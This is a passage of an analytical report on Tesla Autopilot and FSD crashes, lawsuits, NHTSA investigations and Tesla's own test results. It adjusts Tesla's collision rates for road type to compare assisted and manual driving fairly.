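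Mueller and colleagues warn that following only some of their recommendations could increase the danger of drivers disengaging. In 2019, Tesla followed one recommendation but not another. The manual described the roads and conditions Autopilot was designed for, but the car did not limit its use to them. If a system won't switch on outside the conditions it was designed for, even drivers who have never opened the manual can learn its limits.

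### Delray Beach: a highway with driveways

Just before dawn on 1 March 2019, a 50-year-old man was driving his Tesla Model 3 to work through Delray Beach, Florida. He took this route every day and had researched Teslas for several years before buying the car the previous December. He set the cruise control to 69 mph in a 55 mph zone, and 2.4 seconds later switched on Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. About ten seconds after that, the car ran under a semitrailer crossing the road from a farm's driveway. Neither he nor the car had braked, and the crash killed him.

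The road was US Highway 441, which has two lanes in each direction and an earthen median. Thirty-four side roads and private driveways join it in the five miles around the crash site. NTSB investigators described the highway as an urban principal arterial and concluded that it was clearly outside Autopilot's design domain.

A driver could easily have thought otherwise, because the manual said Autosteer was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads" and this road had "Highway" in its name. US 441 has bicycle lanes on both sides, so it would not count as a highway under the UN regulation, which requires a highway to separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. The manual's condition about cross traffic was much clearer than its use of the word "highways".

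The car permitted Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. The NTSB noted that Level 2 systems could already identify the type of road and determine whether they were designed for it, but Autopilot did not restrict itself in this way. It also did not warn the driver to put his hands on the wheel. The car had detected no hands for the last 7.7 seconds, and at that speed the first alert would have come after about 25 seconds.

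The investigators named the truck driver's failure to give way as a probable cause, combined with the car driver's inattention, which they attributed to overreliance on automation. They also found that Tesla contributed by failing to restrict the system to the conditions it was designed for, as did the federal road safety regulator by failing to develop a way to check such restrictions. The system was weak at this crossing, but the investigators found that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to react.

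Tesla told the investigators that its collision warning and emergency braking were not designed for crossing traffic, and that the vision system had not tracked the truck consistently. The crash is therefore evidence of a mismatch between *D* and *P*. Too few examples of crossing trucks in the training data might explain the tracking failure, but the report doesn't describe that data, so the crash can't be counted as evidence of inadequate training.

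Tesla had already addressed the question of roads during the investigation of another fatal crash, in Mountain View, California. It stated that design domain limits "are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems", because the driver decides where using the system is acceptable. It maintained that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive. The driver does choose the road at Level 2, but that doesn't make the system any better at detecting a trailer across its path, and drivers need to know about that weakness when they choose.

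### Key Largo: a stop sign on a familiar road

Eight weeks later, on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone. Claims Journal (2026) reports that he bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and the two people standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

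McGee was on Card Sound Road, which he drove every week, and had passed a stop sign at the intersection. If his manual set the same conditions as the one quoted in the Delray Beach report, a road with cross traffic was outside Autopilot's domain. According to Tesla, the manual also warned that the car would not stop for a stop sign and that the cruise control would not brake while the driver pressed the accelerator. McGee testified that he had never read the manual.

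The car let him use Autopilot there anyway. In the last 75 seconds, it gave one audible alert and four visual warnings. These were about holding the wheel, watching the road, or cruise control not braking. None of the warnings Tesla describes were about the type of road.

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective because it lacked geofencing to keep it off roads like this one, it monitored drivers poorly, and its emergency braking did not respond to obstacles outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla had not given adequate warnings. The court largely rejected Tesla's attempt to put all the blame on the driver and let the main design claims go to a jury, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

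The jury awarded $243 million against Tesla on 1 August 2025, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). It found Tesla 33% responsible, and $200 million of the award was punitive damages. The verdict doesn't show that the jurors objected to the lack of road restrictions. In its motion, Tesla complained that nobody could tell which of the four theories the jury had accepted.

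Tesla replied that almost no one in the industry used geofencing. More than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, and only the Cadillac CT-6, a hands-free car that depended on maps, had a geofence. Tesla added that industry guidance left the choice of road to the driver, and that restricting Autopilot would have taken a safety feature away from careful drivers. The comparison is a reasonable defence against the charge that Tesla fell below the standards of the time. It also means that, in 2019, buyers of many other cars couldn't count on the car to enforce the limits in its manual.

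Tesla also denied that a geofence would have prevented the crash. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, overriding the cruise control, and his hands had been on the wheel for at least 20 seconds. He knew about the stop sign and agreed that on earlier trips the car had stopped there only because he braked. This objection is stronger than any Tesla could have made about Delray Beach, where the driver had left both speed and steering to the car. But the facts about his pedal and hands don't settle the main question, which is whether McGee would have searched for his phone for so long if he had known that only he was steering.

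In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Claims Journal reports. Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending on 9 July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) records a brief from that day urging the appeals court not to create a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court the same day to reverse the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek.

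In 2025, a Florida state appeals court had instead ruled out punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, a lawsuit over the Delray Beach crash, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misusing Autopilot. Tesla argues that the state ruling should bind Bloom's federal court. Until the appeal is over, American carmakers can't be sure how far a warning in the manual protects them if the car still lets drivers ignore it.

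### Questions to take to the documents

A buyer or fleet manager can usually answer these before anyone drives the car:

- Which system, computer and software version does this car have, and does the manual describe that version?
- For which roads did the maker design it, and does the manual exclude junctions, cross traffic or bad weather?
- Does the car refuse to switch the system on elsewhere, or does the manual merely tell the driver not to?
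- Which of the regular routes are on the map of permitted roads, if there is one?
- What does the car do at a boundary: warn the driver, hand back control or keep driving?

Public documents generally leave these unanswered:

- How much of the training data came from streets like the ones on these routes?
- Which of its own limits is the car unable to detect?
- How well does this version handle a particular junction, in the rain or at dusk?
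- Where will the people who drive this car actually switch the system on?

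## What goes wrong on city streets and what goes wrong on highways

Carmakers publish little about how their systems fail, so drivers have to rely on investigations, complaints and road tests. Most of this evidence concerns Tesla's FSD, which works on city streets and highways. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has been investigating it since October 2024. All the evidence here predates version 15 of the software, which may have fixed some faults and introduced others.

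### How long a driver has to act

A mistake in town happens at a lower speed but often leaves less time to correct it. Suppose the car should stop for something ahead. Drivers usually brake gently, at about 2 metres per second squared, while hard braking on a dry road gives about 7. A supervising driver gets the first sign of trouble when the gentle braking should have begun and hasn't. The last chance comes when only hard braking will stop the car in time. Braking distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *a* is the deceleration, so the time between those two moments is

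*t* = *v*/(2 × 2) − *v*/(2 × 7) ≈ 0.18*v*.

| | 25 mph in town | 70 mph on a highway |
|---|---|---|
| Time between the first sign and the last chance to brake | 2.0 s | 5.6 s |
| Distance at which gentle braking should begin | 31 m | 245 m |
| Stopping distance with hard braking, after a 1.5-second reaction | 26 m | 117 m |
| Time to drift out of the lane if the car points 2° off course | 2.2 s | 0.8 s |
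| Energy of the moving car, relative to 25 mph | 1 | 7.8 |

A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has only half a second in town to judge whether the car will stop by itself, compared with about four seconds on the highway. Holding a foot over the brake before reaching a junction is therefore safer than waiting to see what the car does.

The highway figure applies only if the driver is watching the road and can see 245 metres ahead. If the car in front hides a stopped vehicle and swerves around it at the last moment, a two-second following gap leaves 63 metres to stop, but hard braking takes 70 metres even with no reaction time. Steering errors also leave less time at higher speeds. The drift times in the table are for a car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane. A driver whose hands are in their lap can't correct the steering in 0.8 seconds.

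A crash at 70 mph is also much more violent for the people in the car than one at city speeds, because the energy rises with the square of the speed. In town, though, the car may hit a pedestrian or cyclist, and 25 mph can be enough to kill them.

### Red lights, wrong lanes and other failures in town

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened PE25012, an investigation into traffic violations that covers about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most of the reports fall into three groups.

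| Alleged failure | Driver complaints | Crash reports filed by Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light, or misreading the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane, or trying to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a lane for through traffic | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some reports allege more than one failure, so the rows overlap. The complaints are also allegations that NHTSA had not yet confirmed.

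NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 3 December, has the latest official count available of 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. The number may rise a good deal. In January 2026, Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand for possible violations, although its keyword search had also picked up many unrelated items (NHTSA, 2026). A later notice gave the company until 13 April for some of its answers (NHTSA, 2026).

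At least some of the cars that ran red lights had stopped first. Some drivers complained that the car had failed to detect the signal correctly or had shown the wrong colour on its screen. When that happens, an attentive driver can spot the error before the car moves. If the screen is right and the car sets off anyway, the driver has no warning until it moves, so the driver should keep a foot ready to brake for as long as the light is red.

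Several of these incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA took this as a sign that the problem might be repeatable, and understands that Tesla has since dealt with it there. NHTSA hasn't published the cause. It may be a conflict between the camera data and the map, since in its December letter NHTSA asked Tesla about such conflicts in every crash. If failures are tied to particular intersections, a car that has run a red light at one is likely to do so there again, even if it has a good record at others.

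Cars sometimes entered an opposing lane with little notice to the driver or opportunity to intervene. Supervision works only if the driver has time to step in, so NHTSA asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened, and to provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation.

The investigation doesn't give separate counts for unprotected left turns, roundabouts or pedestrians. The causes in the table below are mostly inferences from how driving networks learn. The times are worked examples that use the same braking figures as before and include the driver's reaction time.

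| Situation | What can go wrong | Warning sign | Time left before hard braking must begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting at a red light | The car misreads the signal or follows one meant for another lane | Wrong colour on the screen, or the car starts to creep | 2.5 s, with crossing traffic 8 m away |
| Approaching a signal or stop sign at 25 mph | A truck or a tree hides it from the cameras | The car isn't slowing for a sign the driver knows is there | 2.0 s |
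| Turning into another road | The car chooses the lane for oncoming traffic | The planned path on the screen crosses the centre line | Under 2.7 s, when the cars would meet, if the other is 60 m away and both are doing 25 mph |
| Unprotected left turn | The car misjudges the gap in oncoming traffic | It moves off when the driver would have waited | 1.5 s, with the oncoming lane 3 m away |
| Entering a roundabout at 15 mph | The car misjudges a gap or picks the wrong lane | It isn't slowing for a vehicle already going round | 1.2 s |
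| Pedestrian at the kerb, car at 25 mph | The car predicts that the person will wait | The person is looking elsewhere and the car keeps its speed | 2.0 s if they are in view, 0.5 s if they step out 15 m ahead |
| Rail crossing at 25 mph | The car misses the signals, or follows a queue onto the tracks | Flashing lights and no braking, or no room on the far side | 2.0 s |

In an unprotected left turn, braking late can make things worse, because a car that brakes halfway across stops in the path of oncoming traffic. Crossing 15 metres from a standstill takes nearly four seconds at gentle acceleration, and an oncoming car at 40 mph covers about 70 metres in that time. Overruling the system is safest before the car moves off. After that, accelerating out of the way may be better than stopping.

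Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3 drove past a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field, and that Tesla's data confirmed its driver assistance was on. Electrek cautions that nobody outside Tesla knows whether this was FSD or Autopilot, or whether the system caused the crash. The difference matters because FSD is supposed to stop for stop signs, while Tesla's manual in the Key Largo case warned that Autopilot would not. Running the sign would therefore be a failure if the car was on FSD, but a known limit if it was on a similar version of Autopilot.

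Rail crossings are part of the investigation because US senators, including Richard Blumenthal, pressed for an inquiry in September 2025. They cited a growing number of near-collisions, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). NHTSA now includes violations at crossings in its definition of the alleged defect but hasn't published a count. Even if violations are rare, a driver can take over well before every crossing with almost no effort.

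### Stationary vehicles, sudden stops and lane changes on highways

The system can fail in several ways on highways, even though they have no cross traffic or crossings. The times in this table are again worked examples and assume 70 mph unless stated otherwise.

| Situation | What can go wrong | Warning sign | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle or closed lane | The car detects it late, or the vehicle in front hides it | Brake lights, flares, cones, or several cars changing lanes | 5.6 s if visible from 245 m, none if hidden until 63 m |
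| Unexplained braking | The car reacts to a hazard or bend that isn't there | It slows on a clear road, perhaps with an odd message | 3 s before it has lost 20 mph, if it brakes at 3 m/s² |
| Debris in the lane | The car drives over it instead of moving aside | The driver sees it and the planned path stays straight | 3.2 s to reach it from 100 m |
| Construction lane at 55 mph | Old and new markings conflict, or the lane is very narrow | Doubled or shifted lines, or small jerks of the wheel | 0.6 s to leave a 3 m lane at 2° off course |
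| Exit ramp with a 35 mph bend | The car brakes too late, or follows the wrong line where the lanes divide | It hasn't begun to slow as the bend approaches | 4.2 s before hard braking must begin |

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, where police were dealing with an earlier fatal crash. Cones, flares and emergency lights marked the closure. The car hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on. The police had not confirmed that FSD was on, so the crash is weak evidence about the software. If his account is true, the car didn't respond to an obstacle that an awake driver could have seen from far away, and the monitoring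 system didn't stop him from sleeping.

Cars using driver assistance have also been hit while stopped on highways. On 6 October 2025, at about 9.25 pm, a semi hit a 2020 Tesla Model 3 that was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, and pushed it into another. The 43-year-old driver of the Tesla died. On 31 October, just after 3 am, a pickup hit another 2020 Model 3 that had stopped on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and the Tesla's driver died. In both cases, Tesla reported to the regulator that the car's speed was 0 mph and that driver assistance was "verified engaged", according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*.

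FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025) reported the next day that the Florida Highway Patrol said it was unclear why the cars had stopped. Electrek linked the crash to Tesla's filing but doesn't claim that the system caused the death. The software may have braked for a hazard that wasn't there. Or the drivers may have stopped responding because they were asleep or ill, and the system did what Tesla designed it to do. Tesla says the system gives increasingly urgent warnings, then slows the car to a complete, controlled stop if the driver doesn't react.

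That response can leave a car standing in traffic. OECD's *Intoxicated Driver Relies on Tesla Autopilot, Car Stops on Florida Highway* (2026), a machine-written incident summary, describes how a drunk 37-year-old woman fell asleep with Autopilot on and the car eventually stopped on the highway. Stopping is probably better than driving on with nobody awake, but a driver approaching from behind at highway speed still has to avoid the stationary car.

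Public records rarely settle such questions. Carmakers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash caused an injury, a death or a tow. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla withholds the description of what happened in 99.9% of its reports. Tesla also withholds the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved area. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their descriptions. Lambert and his colleagues match Tesla's reports to local news by place, vehicle and time, which can identify a crash but not its cause.

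In one of the matched crashes, a 2024 Model Y left Interstate 35 near Pattonsburg, Missouri, and hit a fixed object, killing a woman. Electrek established only that driver assistance was on. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more matches. These cases show that people die on highways with the system on, but the crashes can't be sorted into steering errors, missed obstacles and drivers' own mistakes.

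A driver may cause a crash even when the system is on. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house. FSD was on, but the driver had manually overridden it before the crash, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). Counting this crash as an FSD failure on a residential street would be wrong without knowing what the override did.

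### Glare, fog and dust

Bad visibility affects these cars on both city streets and highways. NHTSA opened its second investigation in October 2024 over four crashes. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) puts the number of vehicles under investigation at 3,203,754. It lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents that may be related.

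FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and introduced software that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only just before impact. NHTSA also found that FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A driving network produces a path even from washed-out images, so the car may appear to drive normally when visibility is very poor. If the detection software misses the problem, the car keeps driving and its behaviour gives the driver no warning. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July, raises the concern that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

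The best warning sign is a difference between what the driver sees on the road and what the car's display shows. If the display doesn't show a truck that the driver can see ahead, for example, the driver should take over at once. Low sun, fog and dust clouds are good reasons to take over earlier, without waiting for an alert. In fog with 75 metres of visibility, even an alert driver can stop in time only from below about 53 mph, so a car doing 70 mph is already going too fast for braking to be enough.

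Newer software may help, but it's hard to tell how much. Associated Press (2026) reported Tesla's claim that its updates would have prevented three of the nine crashes, which still leaves six. NHTSA says only that the update "may have affected" three of them. In April 2025 Tesla also claimed that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates the loss of performance in glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when the update to the detection software had gone out or which cars had it, and owners can't easily find out either.

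There may have been more than nine crashes, since Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labels had kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently. The public documents don't sort the nine by type of road. In July, NHTSA asked for the road class of each crash and for material on an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what the company knew about the limits of cameras.

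Tesla has settled a lawsuit over the death of Johna Story in the 2023 Arizona crash that prompted the investigation, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. Because of the settlement, no jury will decide what role the cameras played.

### What road tests found

Independent testers can see mistakes that never lead to a crash or complaint. In 2024, AMCI Testing drove 1,000 miles with FSD and had to intervene more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles. The car ignored a red light and crossed into oncoming traffic. *Tesla FSD gets worse at driving, NHTSA opens new investigation* points out that these two failures later dominated the complaints to NHTSA. The software has changed a great deal since the test, and the total doesn't separate interventions in town from those on the highway.

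Edmunds' *Is Our Tesla Model Y's Full Self-Driving Tech Really Worth $8,000?* comes from a team that had driven a 2026 Model Y for more than 4,000 miles, though not all with FSD on. The reviewer used FSD for about half of a 500-mile trip and found it most useful on an open freeway or in a slow traffic jam. The review doesn't count errors by type of road, but it describes two highway problems in detail.

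The first problem occurred with Autopilot on, not FSD. At every intersection along one straight stretch of highway, the car suddenly slowed by about 20 mph and displayed a message about curves that didn't exist. The reviewer worried that the drivers behind him wouldn't expect it to slow down. The second problem was that FSD didn't steer around potholes or pieces of tyre within its lane. When he steered around them himself, turning the wheel slightly too far switched off the whole system. A driver who makes a small correction at 70 mph should therefore be ready to control the speed as well as the steering.

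He also wrote that on an open freeway he could let FSD drive while he stretched or reached into the centre console. This is understandable, since little usually happens on an open freeway, but at 70 mph a car travels 63 metres in the two seconds a driver looks away. A stopped car ahead is most dangerous to a driver who has had nothing to correct for an hour.

### Tesla's tests in six European cities

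Tesla reports much better results from its own tests on fixed routes in six European cities. It ran more than 230,000 tests, and more than 99% passed. Each test was one encounter with a predefined feature, such as a traffic light, a roundabout or a crosswalk. Drivers meet these features many times a day, so failures can add up even at this pass rate. The daily numbers below are only examples.

| Feature | Pass rate | Failures per 1,000 | Met per day | Average time between failures |
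|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 98.9% | 11 | 4 | 23 days |
| Intersection | 99.2% | 8 | 15 | 8 days |
| Crosswalk | 99.7% | 3 | 10 | 33 days |
| Yielding to a cyclist | 99.9% | 1 | 2 | 500 days |

For a driver who passes through four roundabouts a day, a failure rate of 1.1% means 4 × 0.011 = 0.044 failures a day, or about 16 a year. If each roundabout is an independent trial, the chance of at least one failure in a week is 1 − 0.989²⁸, or about 27%. The driver could easily go three weeks without seeing a failure and conclude that the car handles roundabouts reliably.

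How worrying this is depends on what Tesla counts as a failure. The overview in its filing gives pass rates but doesn't define a failed test. It also reports zero "safety-critical events", so by Tesla's own standard none of the roughly 77 failures in 6,974 roundabout tests was that serious. The failures may have included hesitating, choosing the wrong lane or missing an exit, but also mistakes that a test driver corrected before they became dangerous. Those mistakes would be much more serious if an ordinary driver wasn't paying attention.

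The European results don't contradict the American complaints. A system that passes 99.2% of intersections would still fail many times across a fleet of millions. The tests also used set routes, which work well for comparing software versions or weather conditions but less well for predicting what the car will do at a junction outside those routes.

The 1.1% figure is an average, so some roundabouts may be riskier than others. Repeated incidents in Joppa suggest that failures could cluster at particular intersections. If most roundabout failures also came from a few awkward locations, one commuter might see none in a year and another might see one every week. Someone who drives the same four roundabouts every day needs to know how the car handles those four in rain, low sun and clear weather.

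## Reading failure rates by type of road

A system's collision rate depends on how well it drives and which roads people use it on. Tesla's European filing makes it possible to separate the two because it lists collisions and miles in North America for each of its four road classes. The figures cover FSD on Tesla's newer computer from January to October 2025, so they predate version 15.

### A pooled figure that fits no road

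Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or another non-reversible restraint deployed. It attributes the collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the driver takes over just before it happens. Dividing miles driven by the number of collisions gives the average distance between them.

| Road class | Major collisions with FSD on | Million miles | Million miles per collision | Collisions per million miles |
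|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 1,206 | 8.5 | 0.118 |
| Arterial | 29 | 201 | 6.9 | 0.144 |
| Urban collector | 162 | 423 | 2.6 | 0.383 |
| Local access | 49 | 82 | 1.7 | 0.597 |
| All roads | 382 | 1,912 | 5.0 | 0.200 |

The pooled figure of 5.0 million miles doesn't fit any of these types of road, and is far too low for highways and three times too high for local roads. It reflects the mix of roads on which owners used FSD, with 63% of the miles on highways. If they had used it on the mix of roads that people drive by hand, with the same rate on each type, the figure would be 3.8 million. For an owner who used FSD only on urban collectors and local roads, in the proportions above, it would be 2.4 million.

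Drivers can work out a figure for their own mix of roads by multiplying the collision rate for each class of road by the share of their miles on it, adding the results, and dividing 1 by the total to get million miles per collision. Averaging the distances between collisions gives the wrong figure. With the miles in the table, it gives 6.7 million instead of 5.0 million, because the long distances between highway collisions outweigh the short ones in town.

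All these rates are for cars with a driver supervising the system. If the system makes a mistake and the driver corrects it in time, the mistake does not appear in the table.

### Hard roads and weak spots

FSD's collision rate is about five times higher on local roads than on highways. The gap is almost the same when people drive Teslas manually, so it is not good evidence that FSD had too little training data for local roads. The manual rates below are for cars with active safety features.

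| Road class | Manual rate per million miles | FSD rate per million miles | FSD rate divided by manual rate | Manual rate compared with highways | FSD rate compared with highways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.213 | 0.118 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| Arterial | 0.459 | 0.144 | 0.31 | 2.2 times | 1.2 times |
| Urban collector | 0.760 | 0.383 | 0.50 | 3.6 times | 3.3 times |
| Local access | 0.999 | 0.597 | 0.60 | 4.7 times | 5.1 times |

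Write *f* for FSD's rate on a road class, *m* for the manual rate, and *q* for *f*/*m*. The gap between local roads and highways then splits into two factors:

*f*(local)/*f*(highway) = [*m*(local)/*m*(highway)] × [*q*(local)/*q*(highway)]

5.07 = 4.69 × 1.08

The factor of 4.69 reflects how much harder local roads are for human drivers. Only the factor of 1.08 reflects FSD being relatively weaker there, and with only 49 local collisions, that 8% difference could easily be due to chance. On urban collectors the second factor is 0.91, so FSD's advantage over manual driving is slightly larger there than on highways.

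FSD compares best with manual driving on arterials, where its failure rate is 69% lower. Arterials supply only 11% of FSD miles, so performance doesn't simply follow mileage. Tesla says traffic flows similarly on arterials and highways, so much of what a network learns on one may carry over to the other. People also crash twice as often per mile on arterials as on highways, which leaves a system more room to do better.

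Minor collisions follow the same order, with arterials best and local roads worst, but the differences are small. Tesla counts a collision as minor when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds but no restraint deploys. FSD had 1,153 minor collisions, three times as many as major ones. Its rate was 0.48 of the manual rate on highways, 0.41 on arterials, 0.48 on urban collectors and 0.52 on local roads.

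FSD's advantage depends on which manual drivers it is compared with. Tesla owners driving manually on local roads have 0.619 major collisions per million miles in Europe and 0.999 in North America. FSD's North American rate of 0.597 is 40% below the manual rate there but only 4% below the European one, too small a difference to be meaningful. On highways, FSD's rate equals that of European owners driving manually. Roads of the same type can be much safer in one place than another, and part of FSD's advantage in North America comes from the higher collision rate of manual drivers there.

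Tesla also compares FSD with its cars that have no active safety features, mostly early Model S and Model X vehicles. FSD's rate is 10% to 29% of theirs, depending on the road, but that gap also includes the effect of other improvements in Tesla's cars since then. The cars with active safety features are a better baseline for an owner deciding whether to use FSD, because the owner's car has those features either way.

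Emergency braking data give some evidence that human supervision hides a weakness in FSD on local roads. In North America, automatic emergency braking activated 84% less often per mile on local roads with FSD on than in manual driving, FSD's largest advantage on any road class. The result was quite different in Europe, where Tesla's test drivers used FSD with as little human input as possible.

| Road class | Emergency braking per million miles: FSD with Tesla's European test drivers | European owners driving by hand |
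|---|---|---|
| Highway | 8 | 113 |
| Arterial | 7 | 304 |
| Urban collector | 119 | 454 |
| Local access | 683 | 654 |

FSD's advantage on local roads disappeared when the people supervising it were trained to leave it alone. American owners may be taking over, or switching FSD off, before a situation on a narrow street leads to an event. European streets may also be harder for a network trained mostly on American driving, and Tesla's testers may have chosen difficult ones. The local figure comes from only 37 events in 54,000 miles and mixes several software versions. It is a good reason not to treat the ratio of 0.60 as a measure of what the software can do alone, but it isn't enough to establish that FSD is weak on local roads.

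### Comparing on the same mix of roads

Over all roads together, FSD had 0.200 major collisions per million miles and manual driving had 0.507. The ratio is 0.39, or 61% fewer collisions. Some of that advantage exists only because people drive by hand more often in town. Standardisation removes this part by giving both groups the same mix of roads:

1. Take each road class's share of manual miles: 45.7% highway, 10.0% arterial, 33.0% urban collector and 11.3% local access.
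2. Multiply each share by FSD's collision rate on that class, which gives 0.054, 0.014, 0.127 and 0.067.
3. Add these up. FSD would have 0.262 major collisions per million miles on the manual mix of roads.
4. Divide by the manual rate of 0.507. The ratio is now 0.52, or 48% fewer collisions.

We can also reverse the calculation by applying the manual rates to the miles that owners drove with FSD. Those miles would then have produced about 752 major collisions. The actual number was 382, a ratio of 0.51. The two answers are close because FSD's advantage is fairly similar across the road classes that account for most of the miles.

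So about half the collisions remain after the correction, which is still a large advantage. However, standardising by road class does not account for differences in weather, traffic or time of day within a class.

Tesla advertises much larger reductions on its support page: "7x fewer major and minor collisions and 5x fewer off-highway collisions". The filing reports 2.5 times fewer major collisions than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, or 1.9 times fewer after standardising. The off-highway figure is 2.2 times fewer. The advertised multiples probably use a weaker baseline.

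One such baseline is the "U.S. average" in Tesla's safety report. Tesla says it divides all the miles driven in the country by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger car needed a tow. These national sources don't separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does, so the company estimates the split using data from its own manual drivers. In the 2025 table, those drivers' collision rate is 0.42 times their overall rate on highways and 1.49 times elsewhere. Tesla multiplies the national collision rate by ratios like these to get a "U.S. average" for each type of road.

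Tesla argues that its drivers are reasonably representative because it has over three million vehicles across every state. They may be, but the method can't show whether other Americans have the same gap between highways and town. Waymo researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach, using police reports and mileage data from Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas to calculate separate crash rates for freeways and surface streets.

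### Goodall's correction for Autopilot

People first made this kind of correction for Autopilot, when Tesla published only pooled rates. In 2020, Brad Templeton tried it with national fatality rates, which are a poor guide to crashes in general because a crash at highway speed is more likely to be fatal. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) presents a fuller version that also uses ordinary crashes.

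In Tesla's quarterly reports from 2018 to early 2021, the crash rate with Autopilot was on average 43% lower than with manual driving and active safety features. Goodall used an MIT study that recorded 25 Teslas, mostly around Boston, to determine how much of each kind of driving took place on each type of road. About 93% of the cars' Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of their manual miles. He treated these roads as freeways. He calculated from a separate study of 3,500 American drivers that crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile on other roads as on freeways.

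If *h* is the crash rate on freeways, *p* the share of miles driven there and *k* the number of times higher the rate is elsewhere, the pooled rate is

*r* = *h* × [*p* + (1 − *p*)*k*].

In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. With *p* = 0.93 and *k* = 2.01, the freeway rate *h* is 22.3. On the national mix, with 28% of miles on freeways, the pooled rate would be 38.6. The same adjustment raises the manual rate only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5, so Autopilot's advantage in that quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%.

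Accounting for road type cut Autopilot's average advantage over all 11 quarters from 43% to 10%, so most of the apparent advantage came from its greater use on freeways. In two of the quarters, Autopilot did worse than manual driving.

The remaining 10% advantage is uncertain because Goodall had to assume that *k* was the same for Autopilot as for ordinary drivers. With the other figures unchanged, a *k* of 2.3 would have eliminated it. For Teslas driven manually in 2025, major collisions were 3.5 times as frequent off the highway as on it. Using that ratio as *k* would have made Autopilot look about a third worse than manual driving. But Tesla's highway category is narrower than all roads with a limit of 55 mph or more, so 3.5 can't simply replace Goodall's figure.

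The result also depends on which crashes are counted. Goodall combined severe crashes with those serious enough to report to the police, a combination he judged closest to Tesla's definition. In the same study of American drivers, crashes in which an airbag deployed were about as frequent on freeways as elsewhere, so using those alone would have left Tesla's figures almost unchanged. But there were only around nine such crashes, far too few to rely on.

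Tesla later changed the rates that Goodall had adjusted. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes how the company revised its past reports in January 2023 and merged the two categories of manual driving. The average manual rate in the revised reports was 71.3 crashes per 100 million miles, while the old reports had given 48.7 for manual driving with active safety features. Autopilot's advantage would look much bigger against the new figure, even though neither the cars nor the roads had changed.

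Tesla's 2025 table has a separate rate for each road class and each kind of driving, so there is no need to guess *k*. Goodall used two outside sources to make roughly the same correction that now takes four lines of arithmetic with the table.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

If FSD performed poorly on city streets because it had too little training data from them, its performance there should have improved as that data grew. Tesla gives collision rates for the same ten months of 2024 and 2025.

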